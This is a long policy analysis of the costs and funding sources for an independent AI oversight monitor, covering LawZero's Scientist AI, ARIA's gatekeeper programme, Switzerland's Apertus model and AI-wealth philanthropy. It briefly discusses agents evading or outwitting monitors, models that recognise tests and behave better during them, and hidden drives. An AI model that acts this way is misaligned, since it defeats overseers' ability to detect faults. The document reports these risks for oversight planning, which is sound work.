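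The annual funding depends on the period as well as the total. At the exchange rate in Bloomberg Government's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025), C$300 million is about US$218 million. That would be US$73 million a year over three years, or US$44 million a year over five.

### What US$218 million can buy

The full grant would be about half the low estimate for building a frontier-scale monitor and a sixth of the middle estimate. Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure in two days. But the grant is roughly six times what LawZero had raised from donors, and easily enough to adapt an open-weight model into a monitor or train a smaller one from scratch.

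Staff costs will take up a large part of the grant. LawZero had about 40 people in July 2026, and Ramadori told Patriquin that he could see it growing to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300. The cost estimate assumed $500,000 a year per person. Pay at a Montreal non-profit is probably lower, but even at half that rate, 300 people would use up the whole grant in about three years, leaving nothing for computing.

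A staff of 100 at the same pay would cost $75 million over three years and leave $143 million. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 52 million GPU-hours, three quarters of what one training run of 10^26 operations needs. LawZero would have no money left for the experiments, which normally cost several times as much as the run.

Some of the computing will also have to be in Canada. Riehl reports that LawZero will set up a dedicated system there with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin. It isn't clear whether LawZero will rent the chips or help pay to build the site. At the cost of a typical large data centre, US$218 million would build less than 6 megawatts of capacity, about a sixth of what Google used to train Gemini Ultra, so LawZero would probably do better to rent.

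### The two planned experiments

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that two kinds of experiment could serve as the proof of concept and persuade others to pay the billions needed for a full-scale model.

One option is to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using LawZero's labels and training method. Researchers would then compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. If the LawZero model was more honest and just as capable, the method would be the likely reason. The ordinary model's maker must have published its training data, which limits the choice of models.

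Such experiments are cheap. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, which costs a little over $1 million at the October price. Labelling the data and training the Explainer would add to the cost, but LawZero could have paid for several attempts from its first donations.

However, a frontier run is more than 150 times larger, and the method may not work at that scale. Small models are also poor at deception, which might make the ordinary model look honest. The experiment would then show little difference between the two methods even if Bengio is right about large models.

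The other experiment starts with a strong existing model, preferably before its maker has applied reinforcement learning, and fine-tunes it with LawZero's method. Researchers would measure deception at several points during fine-tuning. Bengio hopes deception will fall as fine-tuning continues, without any loss of ability. Because this experiment uses a much more capable model, it comes closer to showing whether the approach would work in a real monitor.

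LawZero has already had trouble measuring model ability. Bengio says that most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their makers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after LawZero's fine-tuning could mean that the method makes models less capable, or that the original score was inflated. Fine-tuning another copy in the ordinary way, with the same amount of data, would help distinguish between these explanations.

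Neither experiment measures how well the model works as a monitor. A payer would also want LawZero to test its guardrail against agents that are trying to evade it, and to compare it with a developer's monitor that costs the same to run. The results should include both false alarms and misses. This test would need only a fine-tuned model, so LawZero could run it well before anyone had to commit billions.

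### Who would pay for the full model

Bengio first suggests that the AI companies should pay. He thinks they would adopt a safe method if it didn't make them less competitive, and that Scientist AI requires major changes only to the training objective and how the data is prepared. He even expects it to be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in structured steps and look for causes.

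Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing heavily in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand his work, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so its absence will become a less convincing explanation if developers continue to ignore his work. Wiblin suggested that a company that was behind its competitors might be more willing to bet on a new approach, and Bengio thought this plausible.

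If a developer adopts LawZero's method, the oversight model will belong to a company it is supposed to watch. LawZero would then have contributed a better method for in-house monitoring, which could be very useful but wouldn't provide an independent overseer.

Bengio would prefer that a group of governments pay. He argues that no single company or government should control very powerful AI, and that in a group of perhaps ten, one bad member would find it harder to take over. Smaller countries could also use a more reliable kind of AI as a bargaining chip with the United States and China. Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments might join to oppress everyone else, and that companies at least don't have armies. Bengio would start with democracies that agree on clear commitments, though he admits this offers no guarantee.

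Canada and Germany could be the first members of such a group. If ten governments each paid the average of the Canadian and German contributions, they would raise about US$1.1 billion, close to the $1.3 billion needed to build the monitor in the middle case. They would still need money to retrain it every year.

### Independence from two governments and a chip maker

Riehl reports that LawZero says its non-profit status keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures". It has no shareholders who can demand a profit, but a funder can still decline to renew a grant. If the full C$300 million arrives, the two governments will have supplied about six-sevenths of LawZero's known funding.

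Both governments want more from the money than safety. *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025) lists computing capacity, talent and industrial application among the aims of their joint work on AI. When the grant was announced, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning AI that Canada itself controls. Spending part of the money with Canadian data centre companies serves that aim whether or not they offer the cheapest computing.

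These aims don't obviously give either government a reason to go easy on American developers. Pressure to go easy on a Canadian developer seems more likely. Patriquin reports that Solomon has praised LawZero alongside Cohere, a Toronto AI company valued at US$6.8 billion, and that LawZero's vice-president, Catherine Saine, can imagine building LawZero's methods into Cohere's products. If a monitor then detected a serious fault in Cohere's agents, reporting it would embarrass a partner that one of LawZero's two main funders wants to succeed. A similar conflict could arise if the fault were in an agent that one of the governments was using.

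LawZero is also developing products to sell, although it hasn't decided exactly what they will be. Income from customers would make it less dependent on governments, but it may bring another kind of pressure, because those customers might prefer a monitor that interrupts them less.

Nvidia's interests are mixed. It sells chips to the developers that LawZero wants to monitor, so it would lose money if a strict monitor slowed them down. But it would sell considerably more chips if every developer had to run a second large model to check the first. Without knowing the donation's size or terms, it is hard to say how much LawZero depends on it. A single gift that LawZero has already used gives Nvidia much less influence than a supply it can cut off in the middle of a training run.

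The terms that would settle most of these questions don't seem to be public, including whether either government can appoint board members, who will own the trained model, and whether LawZero needs permission to publish its results. LawZero's own summary, *Research*, describes predictions that outsiders will be able to audit and verify, but being able to inspect a prediction doesn't give anyone the right to publish a finding that a funder dislikes.

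Ownership matters especially because Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than AI escaping human control. A government that owned Scientist AI could use it for purposes other than oversight. Canada and Germany could reduce this worry by publishing the grant agreement, letting the non-profit own the model and promising not to link payments to what LawZero finds.

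### Time, scale and the step to an agent

LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and developers may have much more capable agents by then. Bengio, who shares this concern, told 80,000 Hours that the research programme should have something useful to offer whenever time runs out, even if the early versions don't meet all the mathematical conditions. The labelling system and a small or fine-tuned guardrail come first, followed by models with stronger guarantees. He hopes that early guardrails will reduce risks enough to allow time for the rest. This order is sensible, but the version most likely to arrive in time has the weakest guarantees.

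Wiblin raised a related argument for spending the money elsewhere. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% today and simple fixes to the worst problems with current systems would cut it to 10%. Replacing those systems with perfectly safe ones would then remove only the last 10 percentage points, a quarter as much as the simple fixes. Bengio answered that the world should do both, since his approach costs a fraction of what companies already spend. For a funder with a limited budget, the choice depends on whether the simple fixes still need money. Developers can easily afford those fixes themselves, which is a reason for outside funders to support work that developers neglect.

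The objection about scale is harder to answer. Bengio thinks a guardrail can be smaller than the agent it watches because it specialises in harm, but he also says an agent could outwit a less intelligent monitor. Both can be true only if specialising makes up for the guardrail's smaller size. LawZero could test this fairly cheaply by having guardrails of several sizes watch the same agent.

Fine-tuning an existing model means losing the mathematical guarantees. Bengio says ordinary pretraining can give a model hidden drives, and a fine-tuned guardrail would start with any that the original model had. He plans to check for this by measuring deception, but he also warns that advanced models recognise tests and behave better during them. A falling deception score could therefore mean that the model had become more honest or better at spotting the test. Starting with a model that hasn't had reinforcement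 learning should help, but doesn't remove the problem.

An honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio plans to build an agent in much the same way, with a second question about harm to keep it safe. He concedes that a person with bad intentions could remove that check, and he looks to international agreements to deal with such people.

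A funder who wants only oversight should therefore decide in advance whether its money may also pay for the agent. Bengio sees the agent as the more complete solution, since businesses want AI that acts and a guardrail can't make someone else's agent honest. But if LawZero built one at frontier scale, it would compete with the companies it monitors and would need outside oversight itself.

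## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and Switzerland's Apertus model

Canada and Germany chose to fund LawZero, an existing organisation with its own plan. A government can also commission a new laboratory, or train a model itself on public computers. Britain tried to commission a laboratory but cancelled the award before choosing a winner. Switzerland has trained a general language model, Apertus. It was not built for oversight, but it is good evidence of how large a model a public computing centre can train.

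### The gatekeeper idea

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million (roughly US$78 million) and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what an autonomous agent would do in the real world and keeps the agent within agreed limits.

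That is close to an oversight-only model, but the gatekeeper would demand a proof of safety where Scientist AI gives an estimate. For a system that balances an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and everything that might happen to it, and people audit the result.
2. The engineers state the safety requirement as a number. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the controller harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000.
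3. Other AI models train the controller and search for a proof that it meets the requirement from every starting condition in the mathematical model.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple objects that ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try, so finding no problems is weak evidence about the rest. A proof covers every case in the mathematical model. But if engineers left a certain kind of storm out of their model of a power grid, the grid's controller could be proved safe and still black out a city. Most of what a general-purpose agent does, such as answering email or changing a company's software, has no such model. Dalrymple therefore wanted to start with problems scientists already understand well, like power grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

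ARIA's plan never included a frontier-scale training run. It was to fine-tune frontier models that others had pretrained, so ARIA would have depended on their developers. The proof checker makes this dependence less worrying, because it would reject an invalid proof whoever trained the model that wrote it. But no simple program can check a monitor's estimate that the chance of harm is 1%.

### The £18 million award that ARIA dropped

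ARIA wanted a single new organisation to do the machine learning. It was already looking for people to lead the organisation in August 2024, when it published *Request for EOI TA2* (2024). The later call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to one non-profit based in Britain for work in 2026 and 2027, and required applicants to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. The total of £21.6 million, about US$29 million, is just under the $30 million to $50 million that a first monitor adapted from an open-weight model would cost.

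ARIA required the organisation to have excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to make sure its decisions about AI served humanity. The organisation also had to keep most of its work and spending in Britain and explain how it would survive without ARIA's funding. ARIA wouldn't pay companies or universities directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. However, a leading AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit to take the money. The affiliate needed a separate board but could share the company's brand and staff and accept its financial support. Those ties may be acceptable for research on power grids, but they would be a serious weakness in an organisation meant to oversee the company.

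ARIA never made the award. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that this part of the programme "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". Dalrymple explained how this happened in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the cancellation on a call.

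His reason was that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities he wanted the laboratory to develop, so paying a separate team for them had become much less valuable. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. He writes that the £18 million has moved to open-source tools for proving that software and other systems are correct. According to ARIA's programme page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. The tools may still include checks on systems while they run, but ARIA is no longer paying anyone to build the gatekeeper's AI models.

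ARIA's decision to stop was defensible. It avoided spending £18 million on work it no longer believed in, while other kinds of public funder might have carried on because they had already announced the money. But Dalrymple's reason for stopping applies much better to proofs than to oversight. If a developer's new model is good at finding proofs, anybody can use it and check the results, but greater capability alone doesn't make the model an independent judge of that developer's agents. Faster progress arguably makes the need for such a judge more urgent.

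The delay probably mattered as much as the decision. About 15 months passed between ARIA's first search for a team and the announcement that it had stopped. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as the cost estimate assumes, the computing needed for a given level of capability fell about ninefold in that time. A funder that takes more than a year to choose a laboratory needs a plan that still makes sense after such a drop.

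The cancellation also shows a risk of founding an oversight laboratory with public money. A few teams had accepted ARIA money to develop full proposals, which could run to 50 pages and needed conditional promises from other funders. ARIA is unusually independent of ministers, which allowed it to change course in a few conversations. An arm's-length funder can protect a laboratory from political interference, but the laboratory also needs a contract that limits the funder's ability to cancel its support.

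### How large a model Switzerland trained

ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss federal universities, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. The larger of the first two versions has 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that training this model took 15 trillion tokens and about 6.74 × 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 15 times as large.

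Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, using up to 4,096 of them at once. The main run took around 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. That means each chip ran at about 32% of its peak speed, below the 40% assumed in the cost estimate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had to deal with slow file storage, a faulty driver and a bug that crashed parts of the machine. They think a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours with overheads.

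The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, gets over 20 million GPU-hours a year on Alps for more than 800 researchers, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. The table compares Apertus with a run of 10^26 operations at the same speed per chip.

| | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 6 million | 89 million |
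| Share of Alps' total capacity for a year | 6% | 95% |
| Years of the Swiss AI Initiative's computing | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Cost to rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour | $16 million | $240 million |

Switzerland could therefore do the final training run of a frontier-scale model on its existing Alps supercomputer if no one else used the machine for most of a year. Experiments, at the share assumed in the middle case, would take up Alps for more than three further years.

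The Swiss institutions don't seem to have published a total cost for Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus* states that CSCS invested over 10 million GPU-hours in the language model and related research, and that the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also contributed. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss engineering academy SATW, puts the electricity for training at more than CHF 1 million. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained that the universities had spent CHF 10 million on "a modern art performance". The rental price of $16 million is probably a better guide to the computing's value than any of these figures.

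A state that already owns a supercomputer would spend much less cash than the rental price. If electricity for Apertus cost CHF 1 million, a run 15 times as large would need about CHF 15 million of electricity. But other scientists would lose the use of the machine and would object. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, already acknowledges some debate over how much public computing the project uses.

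### How good the Swiss model is

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The fifteenfold shortfall in computing could explain much of that lag, since it equals about 18 months of growth at the sixfold yearly rate. But Apertus also does worse than open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. A monitor needs these skills to follow what an agent is doing in a company's software.

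Some of the weakness comes from rules the Swiss team chose to follow. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used only openly available text and removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if it was collected before they opted out. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that full openness reduces performance because some data is off limits. A government that trained a monitor would probably face pressure to follow similar rules, while the developers it watched might use much more data.

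The same openness is valuable in an overseer. The Swiss team published the training code, the methods for preparing the data and copies of the model from several stages of training, so outsiders can check what went into Apertus far more thoroughly than with most open-weight models. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, could serve as the ordinary model in LawZero's first planned experiment.

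Unlike many public research projects, Apertus has continued past its first release, with version 1.5 released in July 2026 and version 2.0 planned for 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a model with two thirds of the 10^25 operations allowed for a small monitor built from scratch, but nobody has yet shown that public institutions can train and maintain a model at the frontier.

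### Salaries, budgets and elections

Public research programmes often find it easier to provide computers than salaries. The ETH Board gave the Swiss AI Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That is about US$6 million a year, enough to pay a dozen people the $500,000 each assumed in the cost estimate. In its 2026 call for large projects, the initiative offered more than 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over $1.4 million to rent, but at most CHF 200,000 for staff and other research costs, and only in exceptional cases. An earlier call, EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, promised 48 months of engineers' time across all the projects, equivalent to four engineers for one year.

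These figures understate the work that goes into Apertus, because universities already employ most of the researchers. But an oversight project would also need engineers who have trained frontier models, and AI companies can pay them in shares as well as salaries. A new non-profit like the one ARIA wanted could set its own pay. Even so, Dalrymple wasn't sure in 2024 that the programme would attract strong enough people to Britain.

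Public funding also usually has an end date. The Swiss allocation runs out in 2028 and ARIA's programme ends in 2027, while the middle case needs $590 million every year for retraining. Legislatures can also cut spending before then. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss government was considering a CHF 40 million cut in its 2027 budget to offset extra payments for European research programmes, which is twice what the ETH Board gave the AI initiative for four years. A monitor would be hard to maintain through a cut like that, because one missed retraining could leave it a generation behind the agents it watches.

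Buying large computers takes years. Canada announced its C$2 billion computing strategy in the 2024 budget, with the money spread over five years, according to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Applications to build the public supercomputer opened only on 15 April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), so two of the five years had passed before anyone could apply. Renting chips is quicker, so a government that wanted a monitor soon would do better to rent.

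Some programmes don't survive a change of leader. In December 2024 Justin Trudeau's government promised C$15 billion in loans and investment for data centres. The Logic reports that the scheme never launched and that the first budget under Mark Carney didn't revive it. Both prime ministers led the same party, so a monitor's funding could be at risk even without an election defeat. ARIA also changed both its chief executive and the programme's director, but only in the months after it cancelled the award.

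Small states also depend on chips from abroad. SATW considers Switzerland fortunate to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export. A country that wanted to oversee American developers might need the American government's permission to buy the chips.

### New public computing in Canada and Europe

Governments are now planning far more computing than an oversight-only model would need. In its November 2026 budget, Canada promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing, compared with the 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity it has today (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*).

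The 500 megawatts would run roughly 360,000 chips like the H100, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. 25,000 of these chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under four months, using 7% of the power. All the research computing in the middle case, including experiments, would use about a tenth of what the 500 megawatts could supply in a year.

However, Canada plans to use backstops, which are guarantees against losses, and agreements to buy capacity in advance, rather than promise to buy 500 megawatts of computing for public use. Scott explains that data centre builders need large, reliable customers before they can borrow, and prefer established foreign companies to small Canadian ones. The government would guarantee that somebody buys what the small companies have ordered. A non-profit overseer has the same problem, because it has little money of its own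 and no long credit history. The guarantees could help it rent chips on better terms, but it would still have to pay the $840 million for the middle case.

Canada's other computing programmes have different priorities. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*, reports that the government has raised its fund for organisations' computing costs to C$1 billion, with a first call for health and life sciences. The federal industry department, ISED, asks in *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* for sites of more than 100 megawatts that serve a broad range of Canadian clients. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology strategy* (2026) mentions money for AI governance in the same budget, but as a separate item from computing. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the national AI strategy similarly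 puts safety capabilities under its first pillar, on protecting Canadians, and computing under its fourth.

Europe's plans are larger. According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. Building the monitor in the middle case would cost about 4% of that.

Neither Canada nor the EU seems to have reserved any of this capacity for oversight. The closest is the dedicated Canadian system that LawZero will use under its grant. A reservation would be fairly easy to write into the programmes before the centres open. It should specify a number of GPU-hours per year, since OpenAI's 20% pledge showed that a vague share can be worth little. It should also give the overseer a fixed place in the queue, so that urgent commercial jobs can't delay a retraining run that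 the monitor needs.

### The government's own stake in AI

A government that pays for oversight may also want the overseen companies to succeed. CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reports that Canada aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and that critics faulted the strategy for its lack of safety guardrails. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government praises one company, Croptimistic, for its soil-mapping technology. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) report that a new C$500 million fund may take stakes in some Canadian technology companies.

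The guarantees for data centres create a more direct conflict. If a monitor found a serious fault in a Canadian company's agents, the company might lose customers and need less computing than it had ordered. The government could then have to pay for the unused capacity, and its shares in the company might also lose value.

Governments use AI as well. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus, including sensitive ones from its migration office. If a publicly funded monitor detected a public agency's agent leaking such documents, the finding would reflect badly on the monitor's own funder. The risk from this conflict of interest is greater where the state uses AI for policing or defence, because a government can classify the findings.

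Britain's programme had a milder version of the problem. ARIA judged applications partly on their economic benefit to the country and told AI companies that an affiliated laboratory could expand the market for their products. After the change of plan, Dalrymple said AI companies could use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models. He considers this good for safety because a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test. It also means public money for safety helps developers make their models more capable. ARIA is open about this, but an overseer with the same goal would have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

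Some of ARIA's conditions would reduce these conflicts. A state could require an independent board, money from several sources and a mission that later managers can't change. It could also pay for several years in advance and give the overseer the right to publish findings about government agents, with narrow exceptions for security. It would also help if the grant came from a different part of government than the ministry that promotes AI, though both would still answer to the same cabinet.

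Smaller countries have less to lose from criticising American developers, but also less power over them. Switzerland could train a monitor without worrying much about an American company's share price, but it couldn't easily force that company to connect the monitor to agents running on servers in California. The United States could pass a law requiring access, but it depends far more on its developers' success. Some of this difficulty could be avoided if one state paid for the monitor and another legally required developers to connect it, provided the two governments could agree on who sees the results.

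## Philanthropy, including fortunes made from AI companies

Private donors can decide much faster than governments, but until recently they gave too little to AI safety to pay for a frontier-scale monitor. That is changing, but most of the new money consists of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies an independent monitor would most need to watch.

### What the established donors give

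The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and recruitment into the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

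Building the monitor would cost less than half of that $1 billion in the low case. In the middle case, it would cost $1.3 billion, followed by $590 million a year for retraining. Commitments also overstate Coefficient's annual spending, because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three.

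The other well-known donors are Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, and Schmidt Sciences, which was set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. None of them seems to publish a current yearly total for AI safety alone. If these three gave $200 million a year between them, which is only a guess, all four funders together would still fall just short of the middle case. Schmidt Sciences does fund closely related work, as the projects in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include a guardrail meant as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI".

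Coefficient doesn't seem to publish how its grants divide between salaries and computing either, though it encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more of both. The Redwood and Epoch grants come to about $35 million and $23 million a year. Spent entirely on staff, at the $500,000 per person assumed in the cost estimate, they would employ about 70 and 45 people. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems behave as intended. If Resolution spent half of that on computing, it could rent 29 million GPU-hours, about two fifths of what one training run of 10^26 operations needs. Many other grants in the field are far smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an overview of the field's donors, describes one fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

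Coefficient could probably decide on a huge grant quickly. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. ARIA, by contrast, spent about 15 months looking for a laboratory before giving up. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its giving, and one $1 billion grant would take much less staff time than a hundred $10 million grants.

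The harder problem is that a monitor at the middle-case price would displace nearly all of Coefficient's other AI safety work, including the kind of independent testing that would show whether the monitor was any good. A pool that paid for quarterly test attacks on six developers' monitors would cost about $1.4 million a year. At its present size, Coefficient would do better to fund that pool first, along with a monitor adapted from an open-weight model for $30 million to $50 million.

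### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and a stake of about 26%. The foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It is now larger than the Gates Foundation. Building the monitor in the middle case would cost less than 1% of its assets.

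The OpenAI Foundation has given away much less than its wealth suggests. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. But it began that year with only about $14 million on hand, so its 2025 giving isn't a good guide to its future giving. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But it isn't legally a private foundation, so it isn't required to give at that rate.

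The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, without setting a date, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with AI. The grants it has announced in detail are mostly for things other than AI resilience. They include an initial $100 million for life sciences, more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and $50 million for 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

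A monitor would fit the foundation's plans, though. Its resilience work includes a programme on model safety. According to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the programme pays for independent testing, industry standards and research on how to interpret, align and control AI models. Five percent of the promised $25 billion would be $1.25 billion, almost enough to build the monitor in the middle case.

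### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the share price in the last private funding round. Sataua wrote it on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing became public. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which raised the value of the pledges to $112 billion.

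None of this money is available yet. The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they bind nobody (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may also have to wait up to a year from 18 November 2026 to sell their shares, although they might be able to sell some after about 180 days. Work on a monitor that depended on these sales is therefore unlikely to begin before the middle of 2027.

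About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme to donate shares. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion, to which Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion under its matching commitment. Employees can put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities.

Anthropic has also put 5% of the company into a new Public Benefit Fund. The 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value, and suggests that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. By that reasoning, Anthropic would pay for its own monitor from its ordinary budget. An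 outside monitor that also watched OpenAI and Google would have less commercial value to Anthropic, so the fund could reasonably pay for it. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a grant from it would make the monitor as dependent on Anthropic as a direct payment would.

People who study philanthropy doubt that the money will arrive quickly. In ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches donors with scientific projects, adds that it is hard to put charitable money to use. A project to train a frontier-scale monitor would be unusual, because it could spend $1 billion in a year or two if it could hire enough people who know how to train one.

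### A tenth of one founder's pledge

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the founders hold nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Eighty percent of one stake is 192 million shares. If one founder gave a tenth of those, 19.2 million shares, to a new non-profit that will build a monitor, the gift would be about 1.4% of what the seven have pledged together. The table shows the gift's value at the listing price and if the price rises or falls by half.

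| Price per share | Value of the gift | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | $2.4 billion | Building the middle-case monitor and almost two yearly retrainings |
| $83.00 | $1.6 billion | Building the middle-case monitor and half of one retraining |
| $41.50 | $0.8 billion | About 60% of building the middle-case monitor, or building the low-case monitor and retraining it five times |

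Large swings in Anthropic's share price are quite likely. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, a fall of 21% in three trading days.

If Anthropic's value halved because customers wanted less AI, chip rents would probably fall too. If they fell by a third, the research compute in the middle case would cost $560 million instead of $840 million, and the whole programme would cost about $1 billion. The gift would still be about $200 million short. Anthropic might also be cutting its spending on in-house monitoring then, so the donor would have less money when an outside monitor was most useful.

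The monitor could also cause the share price to fall. If the non-profit still held its 19.2 million shares and published a finding that cut the price by 10%, it would lose $160 million of its budget.

### Donors who own part of the company

The non-profit can avoid that loss by selling the shares as soon as possible. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity, so an overseer endowed with Anthropic shares would break that rule from the first day. The sale should be easy, since 19.2 million shares are about 2% of the number Anthropic sold when it listed.

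After the gift, the founder in the example would still own about 221 million shares, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the founder $1.8 billion, more than the gift was worth. If the founder kept the pledge, most of that loss would reduce future donations, but about $400 million of it would fall on the 48 million shares outside the pledge. Even a donor who would never ask the monitor to hide anything would therefore have a strong reason to hope that it finds nothing serious.

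Sataua reports that Anthropic's founders can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. One of the seven founders, Sam McCandlish, defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study. If he helped fund a monitor, he could be a donor to an organisation whose findings his company wanted to redact.

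The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer connection because it controls OpenAI. The foundation's head of resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI and worked there for more than a decade before moving to the foundation in March 2026, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. An overseer that took most of its money from the foundation would struggle to convince people it was independent of OpenAI.

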